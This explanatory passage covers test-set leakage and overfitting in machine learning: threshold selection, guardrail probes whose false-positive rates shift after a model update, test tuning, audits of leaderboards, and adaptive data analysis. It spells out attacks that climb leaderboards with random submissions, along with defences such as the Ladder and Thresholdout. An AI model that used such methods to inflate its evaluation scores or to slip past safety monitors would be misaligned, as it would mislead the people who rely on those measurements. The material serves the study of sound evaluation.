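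The number of lost messages a threshold is allowed depends on how the tests are organized. With 1,000 legitimate messages, a 1% limit on losses and 20 candidates, the simplest correction divides the 5% error allowance by 20, and a threshold passes only if it loses at most one message. If the developer instead tests from the strictest threshold downwards and stops at the first failure, each test can use the full 5%, and a threshold can lose up to four messages and still pass, the same as under the fifth-highest rule.

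The method works for risks that both rise and fall as a setting changes, and for several settings at once. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is. It requires independent examples from the same source as future data, and a model that was finished without using those examples. After using either method, a developer can't get an unbiased estimate from the validation set of anything the method doesn't control. For example, a developer who has capped the false-positive rate still needs test data to measure recall.

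### When the data or the model changes

A threshold can also stop working well after deployment without any leak. The simplest cause is a change in the base rate, the share of messages that are spam. Suppose the filter catches 90% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail. If half the mail is spam, about 99% of the flagged messages are spam. If only 1% is spam, that share drops to about 48%, even though the filter's error rates haven't changed.

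When only the base rate changes, a threshold set for a fixed false-positive rate still meets its target, but one that maximizes F1 or minimizes cost may need to move. If the scores are calibrated, the developer can correct them for the new base rate without labelling more messages, by multiplying each message's odds of being spam by the ratio of the new overall odds of spam to the old. For example, a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, falls to about 0.08 when the base rate drops from 50% to 1%.

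This correction assumes that spam still looks like the old spam and legitimate mail like the old legitimate mail. It fails if the scores themselves shift. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, by Shire and Kim (2026), gives an example from AI safety. A guardrail probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and flags harmful prompts. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version without changing the probes or thresholds.

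The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in the first group. In the second group, also of nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by half or more in one. The groups differed in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so the results don't show which of these mattered. In the worst case, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

A developer who checked only the ranking would have missed this. ROC AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, because it stays the same when all scores rise together. A better check is to estimate the new false-positive rate at the threshold, which Shire and Kim did from the average and spread of the harmless prompts' scores after the update. Across different layers of the models in the first group, their check flagged 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based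 on ROC AUC, and correctly cleared 90% of the others.

To repair the threshold, Shire and Kim ran their stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold on the new scores. This brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the first group. They needed no new labels because they already knew the prompts were harmless. They also cite a concurrent study in which this kind of reset worked only if the harmless inputs came from the population used to validate the original threshold. Changes in the inputs are a harder problem, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) concludes that they remain difficult for both probes and classifiers built from language models.

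Setting a new threshold on local data is legitimate and often necessary. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic model can recalibrate it or choose a new threshold using its own patients, as long as it treats them as validation data. It then has to measure sensitivity, specificity and precision at the new threshold on other local patients, ideally ones who arrive later. A test of the old threshold at another hospital can't replace this measurement.

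The leak occurs when researchers test a published model on a new hospital's patients, adjust the threshold to fit those patients, and then report accuracy on the same patients as external validation. They should first report the result at the original threshold, because it shows how the model would perform if the hospital installed it unchanged. Adjusting the threshold to the test scores without looking at the labels is a milder case. Moon and colleagues found this in Orthrus, another intrusion detector, and classify it as adaptation to the test distribution instead of selection on test labels. The result is informative only for users who could also wait for a whole batch of scores before setting the threshold, which is rarely possible when alarms must be immediate.

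## What happens when models are tuned on the test set itself?

Tuning on the test set raises reported scores, often by a point or two. If researchers tune every model equally hard on it, the ranking hardly changes. The damage is greater when only one entrant tunes on the test set, and greater still when the test data were chosen to differ from the training data.

### Benchmarks that hide their test labels

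Nobody seems to have counted how often researchers tune on test data. In anomaly detection, many choose thresholds this way, but elsewhere the evidence is mostly individual cases. Many of these cases involve ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, or GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. Both benchmarks keep their test labels secret but publish the labels of a validation set, which GLUE calls the development set. Researchers often tune on the validation set and then report their results on it.

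*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) gives several examples. The official ImageNet script for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, scores the network on the validation set after every pass through the training data and keeps the checkpoint with the best score. The code for two image models, DeiT and MAE, labels the validation set "test" in its output. The label shows that the data serve as a test set, but not how much tuning anyone did on them.

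Fregonara and colleagues also list BERT, Google's 2018 language model, which is only partly fair. *BERT* (2018) picked the best of four learning rates for each task on the development set and, for the larger of its two models, kept the best of several random restarts. This is ordinary tuning, and the main GLUE results are a clean test because they come from a server that holds the secret test labels, and each model was submitted only once. Only the supplementary experiments, such as those on model size, report development scores.

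*RoBERTa* (2019), which introduced Facebook's improved version of BERT, is a clearer case. For each task, it tried six combinations of batch size and learning rate, used the development score to decide when to stop training, and reported the median development score over five seeds. Using the median avoids the extra bias of picking the luckiest seed, but the paper still chose settings and reported scores on the same examples. RoBERTa also has scores from the secret test set, but they come from ensembles of five to seven models per task, so we can't measure the bias by comparing them with the development scores.

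*TRANS-BLSTM* (2020) copied BERT's tuning procedure, including the choice of the best restart, but compared its models on the development set. At the smaller model size, TRANS-BLSTM averaged 85.35% on GLUE and BERT averaged 84.63%. At the larger size, the averages were 86.50% and 85.59%. Both TRANS-BLSTM and BERT were tuned in the same way, so some of the bias should cancel. Still, the improvements are under one point, and tuning on the test set can alone produce gains of that size on a single GLUE task.

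ImageNet researchers could easily tune on held-out training images instead of the validation set. *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k* (2022) holds out 1% of the training images, about 13,000, for tuning and encourages others to stop making design choices on the validation set. *DeiT III* (2022) checks for overfitting afterwards by comparing accuracy on the validation set and on a newer set of 10,000 similar photographs.

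Fregonara and colleagues suspect that tuning on the test set persists because modern models are expensive to train, and researchers assume that comparing one test-tuned model with another is good enough. Competition also makes the practice hard to stop, because a researcher who tunes properly has to beat published scores inflated by selection bias, and may fail to publish a method that is actually better.

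### An experiment with 36,000 models

To find out whether that assumption is right, Fregonara and colleagues tuned the same models on validation data and on test data. They used five benchmarks: MNIST-1D, a simplified version of the handwritten-digit task; CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten classes; and three GLUE tasks. RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another, MRPC whether two sentences are paraphrases, and CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. For each benchmark they tested eight network architectures, and for each architecture they did 30 runs. A run had four steps:

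1. Draw a training set from all the labelled data, with replacement. Divide the examples that were never drawn, about 37% of the total, equally into a validation set and a test set.
2. Draw 30 random configurations, each with its own learning rate, random seed and a few other settings.
3. Train one model with each configuration and score it on both sets.
4. Find the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score, and subtract the first model's test score from the second's.

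Step 4 gives the gain from test tuning, which the table shows averaged over the 30 runs and then over the eight architectures. The last column is the standard deviation across runs of the properly tuned model's test accuracy, also averaged over architectures.

| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Average gain (points) | Lowest and highest gain for one architecture | Run-to-run variation (points) |
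|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.25 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.80 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 2.26 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.34 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.88 |

All 40 averages are positive, which was almost guaranteed because the test-tuned model is the one with the highest test score of the 30. The gain in a single run is therefore either positive or zero. It was zero in 48% of runs on CIFAR-10, 41% on MNIST-1D and 13% on MRPC, nearly always because the same configuration scored highest on both the validation and test sets.

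If the 30 configurations had been equally good and their errors independent, the expected gain from tuning on the test set would have been about two standard errors, or 4.2 points on RTE. The actual gain was less than half that, presumably because the errors were correlated and some configurations were clearly worse than others.

Fregonara and colleagues also checked whether tuning on the CIFAR-10 test set had found better models. They scored the selected models on 2,000 new images collected to resemble the originals. The models tuned on validation data classified 86.16% correctly, and the models tuned on test data 86.12%. The gain on the original test images was therefore entirely selection bias, though the test-tuned models were no worse than the others.

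In 35 of the 40 cases, the average gain was smaller than the run-to-run variation. The largest exception was DistilBERT on RTE, with a gain of 2.81 points and a variation of 2.25. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the inflation is comparable to ordinary experimental noise.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of the variation comes from drawing a different small test set each time. On RTE, for example, the standard error for 509 examples at 68% accuracy is already 2.1 points. On a public benchmark everyone uses the same test examples, so much of this noise cancels when models are compared. But the gain from test tuning doesn't cancel if only some researchers do it, and averaging over more runs doesn't remove it.

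### What happens to the rankings?

Fregonara and colleagues ranked the eight architectures on each benchmark by average test accuracy. They first gave one architecture at a time its test-tuned score while the other seven kept their properly tuned scores. The favoured architecture overtook at least one rival in 18 of the 40 cases. For instance, the smaller version of BERT rose from fifth place to third on RTE. Only one of the 18 cases was on CIFAR-10, because the gaps between architectures there were mostly much larger than the gains from tuning on the test set.

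They then gave every architecture its test-tuned score. Only two of the 40 moved up, each by one place, and the top architecture stayed the same on all five benchmarks. Both changes involved near-ties. On CoLA, XLNet was 0.14 points ahead of DistilBERT with proper tuning. Test tuning added 0.20 points to XLNet's score and 0.69 to DistilBERT's, so DistilBERT moved ahead.

These rankings use averages over 30 runs, and few researchers can do that many. Eight architectures form 28 pairs. Within a single run, switching all eight to test tuning reversed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 pairs on average, depending on the benchmark, while properly tuned rankings from two different runs disagreed on 2.5 to 7.2 pairs. For someone who ranks models on one run, the random split is therefore a larger source of error than uniform test tuning.

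The rankings survived because every architecture had the same number of attempts on the same examples and received a similar bonus. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the bonuses are unequal, and it has other limits:

- It used only random search. Bayesian search, or a person who reacts to earlier scores, could fit the test set more closely.
- Thirty configurations is a small budget, and each network was scored only once on each set. The PyTorch script picks from every pass through the data, so it compares many more versions. Fregonara and colleagues did try 100 configurations with one MNIST-1D network and much larger data splits, and the gain remained small compared with the run-to-run variation.
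- The CIFAR-10 architectures range from 92.3% to 95.4%, so gains of a tenth of a point had little chance of reordering them. The preserved ranking on that benchmark is weak evidence.
- All the tasks were small classification tasks with images or text.

### Can uniform test tuning be defended?

Machine-learning textbooks forbid any tuning on the test set, and Fregonara and colleagues note that a strict reader could call it academic fraud. They argue that researchers can still learn which model is better if they disclose the practice and compare test-tuned models only with each other. They say that comparing a test-tuned model with a properly tuned one is unfair, and that they don't want to normalize the practice.

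An earlier version of the work, Fregonara's (2026) master's thesis of the same title, covered only MNIST-1D and CIFAR-10. It concluded that consistent test tuning "does not invalidate benchmarks or model selection". The later paper adds the GLUE tasks, where the two swaps occurred, and softens "does not" to "may not".

The weaker claim is well supported for experiments like theirs, in which one team tunes every model with the same budget. Published scores rarely meet that condition, because they come from different teams with different tuning budgets, and a team usually tunes its own method more than the baseline. Comparing published scores is therefore closer to the unfair version of the experiment, where nearly half of the architectures overtook a rival.

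Fregonara and colleagues give researchers a reason not to discard old test-tuned results, but little reason to produce new ones. Even when every model is tuned on the test set in the same way, the scores are too high to report as accuracy on new data. Test tuning is also usually avoidable. In the experiment, validation sets as large as the test sets worked just as well for choosing a model.

### One test-tuned entry on a public leaderboard

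The drug-discovery leaderboards run by Therapeutics Data Commons (TDC) are an example of what happens when some entrants tune on the test set and others don't. The 22 leaderboards are for predicting how a drug candidate behaves in the body, such as how well the gut absorbs it or whether it damages the liver. The field calls these properties ADMET, for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity. Each leaderboard has a fixed test set with 20% of the compounds, and anyone can download the test labels.

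Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, tried to reproduce the top three entries on every leaderboard using only the published code and instructions. Only three of the ten different models passed all their checks. Most of the others failed because the code was missing or wouldn't run.

One developer tuned two models partly on test data, apparently by accident. The developer's code recombined all the compounds and split them again at random before tuning, so some of the official test compounds ended up in the validation set. After Koleiev and colleagues corrected the split, one model fell from first place to third on a leaderboard for predicting how strongly drugs bind to proteins in the blood. The other fell from second to eighth on a leaderboard for predicting gut absorption.

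Koleiev and colleagues then built two versions of their own model, which combines many decision trees, and deliberately tuned one on the test set. For the other, they used cross-validation on the training data to choose which groups of chemical features to include, then ran a Bayesian search over hyperparameters. For the test-tuned version, they ran both steps on the test set. They trained both final models on the training data. The version tuned without the test set reached the top three on two of the 22 leaderboards, while the test-tuned version did so on ten, including five first places.

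| What the model predicts | Honest score and rank | Test-tuned score and rank |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown by liver enzymes (microsomal clearance) | 0.554, 14th | 0.631, 1st |
| Damage to the liver | 0.860, 16th | 0.942, 2nd |
| Damage to DNA (the Ames test) | 0.842, 10th | 0.872, 1st |
| Share of an oral dose that reaches the blood | 0.674, 21st | 0.715, 21st |
| Spread through body tissues | 0.495, 11th | 0.491, 13th |

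The first and last rows show a rank correlation, and the others show ROC AUC. Tuning on the test set could lower the test score in the last row because the search ran on the test compounds instead of the training compounds, so the chosen settings weren't necessarily the best for a model trained on the official training set.

Some of these gains are several times larger than those in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment. The search was more flexible, because it chose among about two dozen feature groups as well as the hyperparameters. Some of the test sets are also tiny, because the smallest ADMET datasets have fewer than 500 compounds, which leaves fewer than 100 for testing. The top entries are often so close together that a small gain moves an entry up several places.

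This doesn't mean that the current leaders cheated. MapLight, one of the three models that passed the audit, was in the top three on 17 of the 22 leaderboards, compared with ten for the deliberately test-tuned model. It uses the same features for every task, so it can't have been tailored to each test set separately, but its developers haven't disclosed how they chose those features, and test scores could have influenced the choice. Koleiev and colleagues also have an interest, since they present their honest model as an example of good practice and list the company Receptor.AI among their affiliations.

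These leaderboards would be an unreliable way to pick the best method even if nobody had tuned on them. They rely on a single split, so their rankings depend heavily on chance. Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, compared eleven methods on the same 22 datasets with nested cross-validation, using ten ways of dividing the compounds and five random seeds. When they kept only one held-out fold and one seed, the method with the best average rank was the same as in the full comparison just 37.2% of the time.

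### When no validation data resemble the test data

In the cases so far, researchers could have tuned on held-out training data instead. This works only if scores on the held-out examples track test scores. *How to train your ViT?* (2021), a study of image models, describes a case where they didn't. The study set aside some ImageNet training images for tuning and used the official validation set as a test set. But some of its models had already been trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that includes the ImageNet training images. The biggest models had memorized the images set aside for tuning, so their scores on those images no longer tracked their test scores. The study switched to tuning on a separately collected set of similar photographs and kept the official validation set for testing.

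Researchers don't have that option when a benchmark is built to test models on an unfamiliar kind of data. VQA-CP is one such benchmark for visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about a picture. It rearranges an older dataset in which most questions beginning "Is there a" have the answer "yes", so a model can do well without looking at the picture. In VQA-CP, the answers that are common in training for each type of question are rare in the test, and vice versa. It has no official validation set, and questions held out from training follow the training set's answer pattern rather than the test set's.

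Teney and colleagues (*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, 2020) found that almost all published methods had used the test set to choose their models. To show the harm, they built some deliberately useless methods for comparison. One uses only the first few words of a question. It counts how often each answer followed those words in training, then guesses at random with those frequencies inverted, so that it often guesses answers that were rare in training. They also held out 8,000 training questions to see how well each method performs on data like the training data.

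| Method | Yes/no questions, test | Number questions, test | All questions, test | All questions, held out from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 43.0% | 12.2% | 38.8% | 64.7% |
| Best earlier method overall | 72.6% | 31.1% | 52.0% | not reported |
| Inverted random guesses | 83.3% | 49.3% | 31.8% | 24.4% |
| Network with random-image penalty, weight 5 | 75.1% | 24.3% | 51.2% | 59.3% |
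| Network with random-image penalty, weight 12 | 83.9% | 41.6% | 55.4% | 54.2% |

On yes/no and number questions, the random guesser beat every earlier method that Teney and colleagues listed, even though it doesn't use the images. It fails on all other questions, which have too many possible answers to guess.

The last two rows show how tuning can lead to almost the same trick by accident. Teney and colleagues took an ordinary network and added training examples that paired the questions with random pictures. They penalized the network for giving the original answers to these examples, which discourages it from relying on the question alone. Somebody who tunes the penalty's weight, a hyperparameter, on overall test accuracy will choose 12, which beats the best earlier method by more than three points.

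But nearly all of the improvement over the ordinary network is on yes/no and number questions, where the penalty makes the network avoid answers that were common in training. Accuracy on the remaining questions rises only from 43.95% to 44.20%, and accuracy on familiar data falls by more than ten points. A weight of 5 is probably better, because accuracy on the remaining questions reaches 45.99% and the drop on familiar data is about half as large.

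Researchers had missed this loss because they usually retrained their method on the older dataset before measuring its accuracy on familiar data. That dataset's answers are more balanced, so the penalty does less harm. With a penalty weight of 12, the retrained network scores 57.2%, compared with 59.9% for the ordinary one. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data and focusing on questions whose answers are hard to guess.

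Tuning on the VQA-CP test set is worse than the CIFAR-10 test tuning that Fregonara and colleagues measured. On CIFAR-10, the search picked up chance features of particular images, so a larger test set would have reduced the gain. On VQA-CP, the search picks up a real property of the test data, the inverted answers, which was supposed to stay unknown. More test questions with the same pattern would make the choice of 12 even more certain.

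Tuning on held-out training questions avoids this problem, though scores on those questions can't predict accuracy on the test questions. Teney and colleagues cite earlier work that still found such questions suitable for setting hyperparameters or deciding when to stop training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz dealt with the same difficulty in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, published in 2020. Domain generalization means training on data from several sources so that the model works on a new one. Suppose a developer has tissue images from four hospitals and wants a tumour detector for a fifth. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe three rules for choosing the configuration:

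1. Hold out some images from each of the four hospitals, pool them and choose the configuration that scores best on the pool. This is cheap, but it assumes that the fifth hospital's images are similar.
2. Train four times with each configuration, leaving out a different hospital each time and scoring the model on that hospital. Choose the configuration with the best average, then train it on all four. This rewards configurations that cope with an unfamiliar hospital, but it takes four times as many training runs, and each of those models learns from only three hospitals.
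3. Choose the configuration that scores best on labelled images from the fifth hospital. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this the oracle. They limit it to one score per configuration, at the end of training, so that nobody can use the new hospital's images to pick a checkpoint as well.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that a method for domain generalization is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters, and that researchers should label results as "oracle" when they used test-domain data to choose them. When all methods were tuned under the same rules, ordinary training on the pooled data did about as well as the specialized methods.

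Which rule is fair depends on what labels the developer will have in practice. If the fifth hospital can label a few hundred images before the detector goes into use, the third rule is ordinary validation, like resetting a threshold on some local patients and testing it on others. If the hospital can't supply any labels, the third rule gives the score of a detector that the developer would have had no way to choose.

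## How can a test set leak when nobody sees its labels?

GLUE and many machine-learning competitions keep their test labels on a server. Entrants upload answers and get back a score, so nobody can train on the labels. But the server calculates the score from the labels, so every score reveals something about them. If a test set has 4,000 yes/no questions, an entrant who changes one answer and resubmits sees the score rise or fall by 0.025 percentage points, which reveals that label. About 4,000 uploads would reveal them all.

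The score of a list of random answers gives about 7 bits of information about the labels, compared with one bit for a single changed answer. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) cites classical results showing that a number of uploads proportional to n/log n is enough to reconstruct all n labels. Ordinary tuning leaks the same kind of information, though much less efficiently, whenever somebody keeps a change because it raised the score.

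How wrong the next score will be depends on how many scores the server has returned and whether later submissions used earlier scores.

### Models fixed in advance and models chosen along the way

Suppose a researcher writes down k models before seeing any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, apply Hoeffding's inequality to each model and add up the probabilities:

P(at least one score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · e^(−2ε²n)

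With 400 models and 4,000 test items, the right-hand side is 5% when ε is 3.5 points, so there is at least a 95% chance that all 400 scores are within 3.5 points of their true values. With 4,000 models, the limit rises only to 3.9 points, because the worst error grows like √((log k)/n).

This calculation fails if the researcher uses earlier scores to choose the next model, a practice called adaptive data analysis. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues describe it as a sequence of queries to one dataset, where each query can depend on the earlier answers. Bayesian search works this way, and so does a person who looks at each score before deciding what to try next.

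The bound now has to cover every model the researcher could have submitted after any sequence of scores. A score on 4,000 questions has 4,001 possible values, so there could be 4,001 different second submissions, 4,001² third submissions, and so on. Putting the total for 400 rounds into the formula gives a limit of 64 points, which is too loose to be useful. The true worst-case error is smaller, but it still grows like √(k/n) for k submissions and n test items, so ten times as many submissions require ten times as many test items to keep the error constant.

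### Climbing a leaderboard without a model

Blum and Hardt showed how to reach this worst case without learning anything about the task. A slightly stronger version of their attack on the 4,000 questions works like this:

1. Upload 400 lists of random yes/no answers.
2. Flip every answer in any list that scored below 50%, so that a list with 49.2% becomes one with 50.8%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer across the 400 lists, and upload the result.

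The final list scores about 60%. On new questions it would get 50%, because all its answers come from coin tosses.

The scores of random lists have a standard error of 0.79 points, so they differ from 50% by 0.63 points on average. After the flipping, the average list is right on 50.63% of the questions. Each question then gets about 202.5 correct votes out of 400 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. When the number of lists k is much smaller than the number of questions n, the majority's expected accuracy exceeds 50% by about √(k/n)/π.

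| Submissions | 95% limit on the error if all models are fixed in advance | Excess score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 points | 5.0 points |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 10.0 points |
| 1,600 | 3.7 points | 19.3 points |
| 4,000 | 3.9 points | 28.8 points |

Blum and Hardt drop the losing lists instead of flipping them, which discards about half the votes and gives a score of about 57%. Feldman and colleagues use all the lists and give more weight to those with scores further from 50%, which would raise the score to about 62%.

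Only the last upload depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough for the attack. That step resembles averaging one's best-scoring submissions, which honest competitors do. Rounding the scores doesn't help much, because the attack still works when they are off by 1/√n, or 1.6 points here. Kaggle, a company that hosts competitions, rounded to five decimal places at the time.

The attack is much weaker when there are many possible answers. Feldman and colleagues proved that with m classes, reaching a given excess takes at least about m times as many submissions, as long as k is small compared with n/m. Their best attack on ImageNet's public validation set, which has 50,000 images, started from a good model and chose only among its top guesses for each image. It gained about 3 points with 5,000 submissions, or one for every ten images. The same ratio gains 10 points on yes/no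 questions.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, called the Ladder, is to publish a new score only when it is clearly better than the last one:

1. The organizer chooses a margin, for example one point.
2. The server scores each new submission but doesn't show the result yet.
3. If the score beats the best published score by more than the margin, the server publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
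4. Otherwise the server shows the old best score again.

A score can rise by a full point only about 100 times, so most uploads return nothing new. This cuts the number of possible score histories after 400 uploads from about 10^1441 to at most 10^531, and further uploads add relatively little.

The Ladder guarantees that the published score stays close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far, whatever the entrants do. With k submissions and n test items, the error is at most proportional to the cube root of log(kn)/n, but the constants in the proof are large. With a one-point margin, guaranteeing with 95% probability that the score is within two points after 400 submissions requires about 6 million test items. For 400 models fixed in advance, 12,000 would be enough.

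In practice the Ladder does much better than its proof guarantees. Blum and Hardt simulated their attack on 4,000 labels against a version of the Ladder that has no proof. It sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. The published score was no further off than the best of as many random lists as the attack submitted would be by chance.

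The Ladder gives entrants less feedback. Someone whose model improves by half a point sees the same unchanged score as someone whose model got worse, so neither can use the leaderboard to compare variants or find bugs. The effect on the rankings may be small. When Blum and Hardt re-scored 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, only sixth and eighth place swapped in the top ten of the final ranking. That competition had little overfitting, so the test shows that the Ladder did no harm there, but it can't show a benefit.

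If each account has its own Ladder, the organizer also has to stop entrants from opening extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for the guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds.

### An attack on the Ladder

The majority vote stalls against the Ladder because, after a few lucky lists, another random list rarely beats the best score by enough. Hardt (*Climbing a shaky ladder*, 2017) found a way around this for an attacker who already knows some of the answers, perhaps because part of the test set is easy. The attacker guesses the other answers at random and gets the known ones wrong on purpose, then corrects the known ones a few at a time until the score beats the previous best by the required margin and the server publishes it. Subtracting the known answers' contribution shows how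 well the random guesses did. The attacker can repeat this until the known answers run out, then take a majority vote as before.

Hardt's remedy adds random noise to both the comparison and the published score. The guaranteed error of this "Shaky Ladder" shrinks like n^(−0.4), apart from logarithmic factors, compared with n^(−1/3) for the original Ladder. Halving the error therefore takes about 5.7 times as many test items instead of eight times as many. Hardt also proved that no leaderboard whose published scores stay very close to the actual test scores can improve on the original rate.

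Hardt simulated the majority vote with the feedback such an attacker could get, to see how much noise is needed. Noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n removed most of the bias. On 4,000 items, that is 4.7 percentage points, which would hide most of the differences competitors care about. On a million items, it would be 0.3 points.

### Thresholdout

The Ladder only keeps track of the best model. A researcher who wants to check many different models against one held-out set can use Thresholdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed for this purpose. The researcher can use the training set freely, but can reach the held-out set only through a program that does the following:

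1. It scores the model on both the training set and the held-out set.
2. It checks whether the two scores differ by more than a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
3. If they don't, it returns the training score.
4. If they do, it returns the held-out score with fresh noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

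Suppose a spam filter scores 96.0% on the training messages and 95.1% on the held-out ones. The developer sees 96.0% and learns only that the held-out score is roughly the same. If another filter scores 99.8% in training and 94.9% on the held-out messages, the developer will probably see a number near 94.9%, and the budget falls by one.

The guarantee is that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out. The required number of test examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so a researcher can ask very many as long as few reveal overfitting. But the constants are again large. For 1,000 questions, a budget of ten and a tolerance of 5 points, the proof requires about 70 million test examples, compared with about 2,100 for 1,000 models fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof aren't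 meant for direct use.

Another drawback is that a neural network often fits its training data almost perfectly, so nearly every question would use up budget. The proof allows any other estimate in place of the training score, such as the score on an ordinary validation set. The vaguer answers can also lead to worse choices, as they did in Schröder's Bayesian searches.

Dwork and colleagues tested a version with milder settings on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by coin toss. Their simulated analyst kept a measurement only if its correlation with the label had the same direction in both sets and was at least one standard deviation in each. About 500 measurements would pass this check by chance. The analyst then built a classifier that combines the votes of up to 500 of the kept measurements.

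With 500 measurements, the classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. The score was inflated for the same reason as in the majority vote. Each measurement that passes is slightly correlated with the held-out labels by chance, and the vote adds up these correlations. Dwork and colleagues point out that ordinary cross-validation wouldn't have prevented this.

When the analyst made the same checks through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 4 points, the classifier hardly overfitted the held-out set. The reported accuracy could still be up to about 4 points off, because Thresholdout returns the training score whenever the gap between the training and held-out scores is smaller than that. In a second experiment, 20 of the measurements had a weak but real link to the label, enough for a perfect analyst to reach about 61% accuracy. The analyst still found a good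 classifier, so Thresholdout hadn't hidden the real pattern along with the false ones.

### Why noise protects a test set

Thresholdout and the Shaky Ladder both rely on differential privacy, a property developed for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's personal data. A procedure is differentially private if changing any one record barely changes the probability of any result. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains that this stability limits overfitting. If no single test example can noticeably affect the answers, a researcher can't use the answers to fit the peculiarities of individual examples. The answers can still reveal patterns shared by many examples, and those patterns probably hold for new data.

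The strength of the protection is a number ε. Changing one record may multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, which is about 1.05 for ε = 0.05. Dwork and colleagues proved that if a researcher picks a model using only answers with this protection, the probability that its average score on n held-out examples is off by more than ε is at most

6 · e^(−ε²n)

For ε = 0.05 and 4,000 examples, this is about 0.03%.

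The theorem holds for any researcher, even a malicious one, because no later use of the answers can weaken their privacy. It also covers long sequences of questions, because several private answers together are still private, though with a larger ε.

Because of that increase in ε, the server must add more noise to each score as it releases more of them if the total protection is to stay the same. To release one accuracy score on 4,000 examples with ε = 0.05, it has to add noise that averages half a percentage point. To release 400 scores with the same total protection, the simplest method needs noise averaging 200 percentage points per score, which would make the scores useless. A more careful analysis lets the noise grow only with the square root of the number of scores. Thresholdout reduces the noise further by counting only the answers that reveal overfitting toward the total ε.

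Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, summarize the known limits of methods that answer every question. With noise, an efficient method can handle about n² adaptive questions, and without further assumptions no method can handle many more. They also proved that without noise, an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any method fail after roughly n log n questions. If the analyst has only an ordinary computer, pseudorandom noise generated from the data is enough, under a standard assumption in cryptography.

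Lyu and Talwar (2024) proved in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* that when examples can take only a limited number of forms, methods based on differential privacy need nearly the smallest possible amount of data. Their proof covers methods whose answers are accurate for both the sample and the population. A guarantee that needs much less data would therefore have to assume something about the person asking the questions.

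### The worst case and the typical researcher

The attacker in these proofs uploads random answers and combines them solely to fit the test labels. Most researchers instead submit models that already get most of the questions right and mostly make the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance and there is less to exploit. They also use the scores inefficiently. Someone who sees accuracy rise by 0.2 points after changing the learning rate may try a similar change next, but won't work out which test items caused the rise.

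*Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) tries to formalize this. It models an analyst's knowledge as a system that changes with each new answer according to unknown rules, and limits how those rules can behave. Depending on the limits, the resulting bounds range from the mild one for models fixed in advance to the severe one for an attacker. Some standard training algorithms satisfy these limits, which may explain why they overfit less than their many adaptive steps would suggest.

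Blum and Hardt suggest another explanation. A researcher who uses the test set only to check whether a new model is well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder, even if the server shows every score. This protection disappears when someone acts on every small difference, which software can do thousands of times. Researchers have tried a one-bit version of the Ladder on AI agents that tune models. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting among human competitors in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions.

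## How much overfitting have reused public test sets shown?

Researchers have tuned image classifiers on the same few public test sets for years. Studies that collected new test images, or compared public scores with hidden ones, found little overfitting from this reuse, far less than in the worst case, where the scores would by now mean very little. The clearest contrary evidence comes from a leaderboard where some companies could try many models in private and publish only the best score.

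### New test sets for old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built a second CIFAR-10 test set as much like the first as they could. The original images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails that search engines returned for about 75,000 nouns. The work had four steps:

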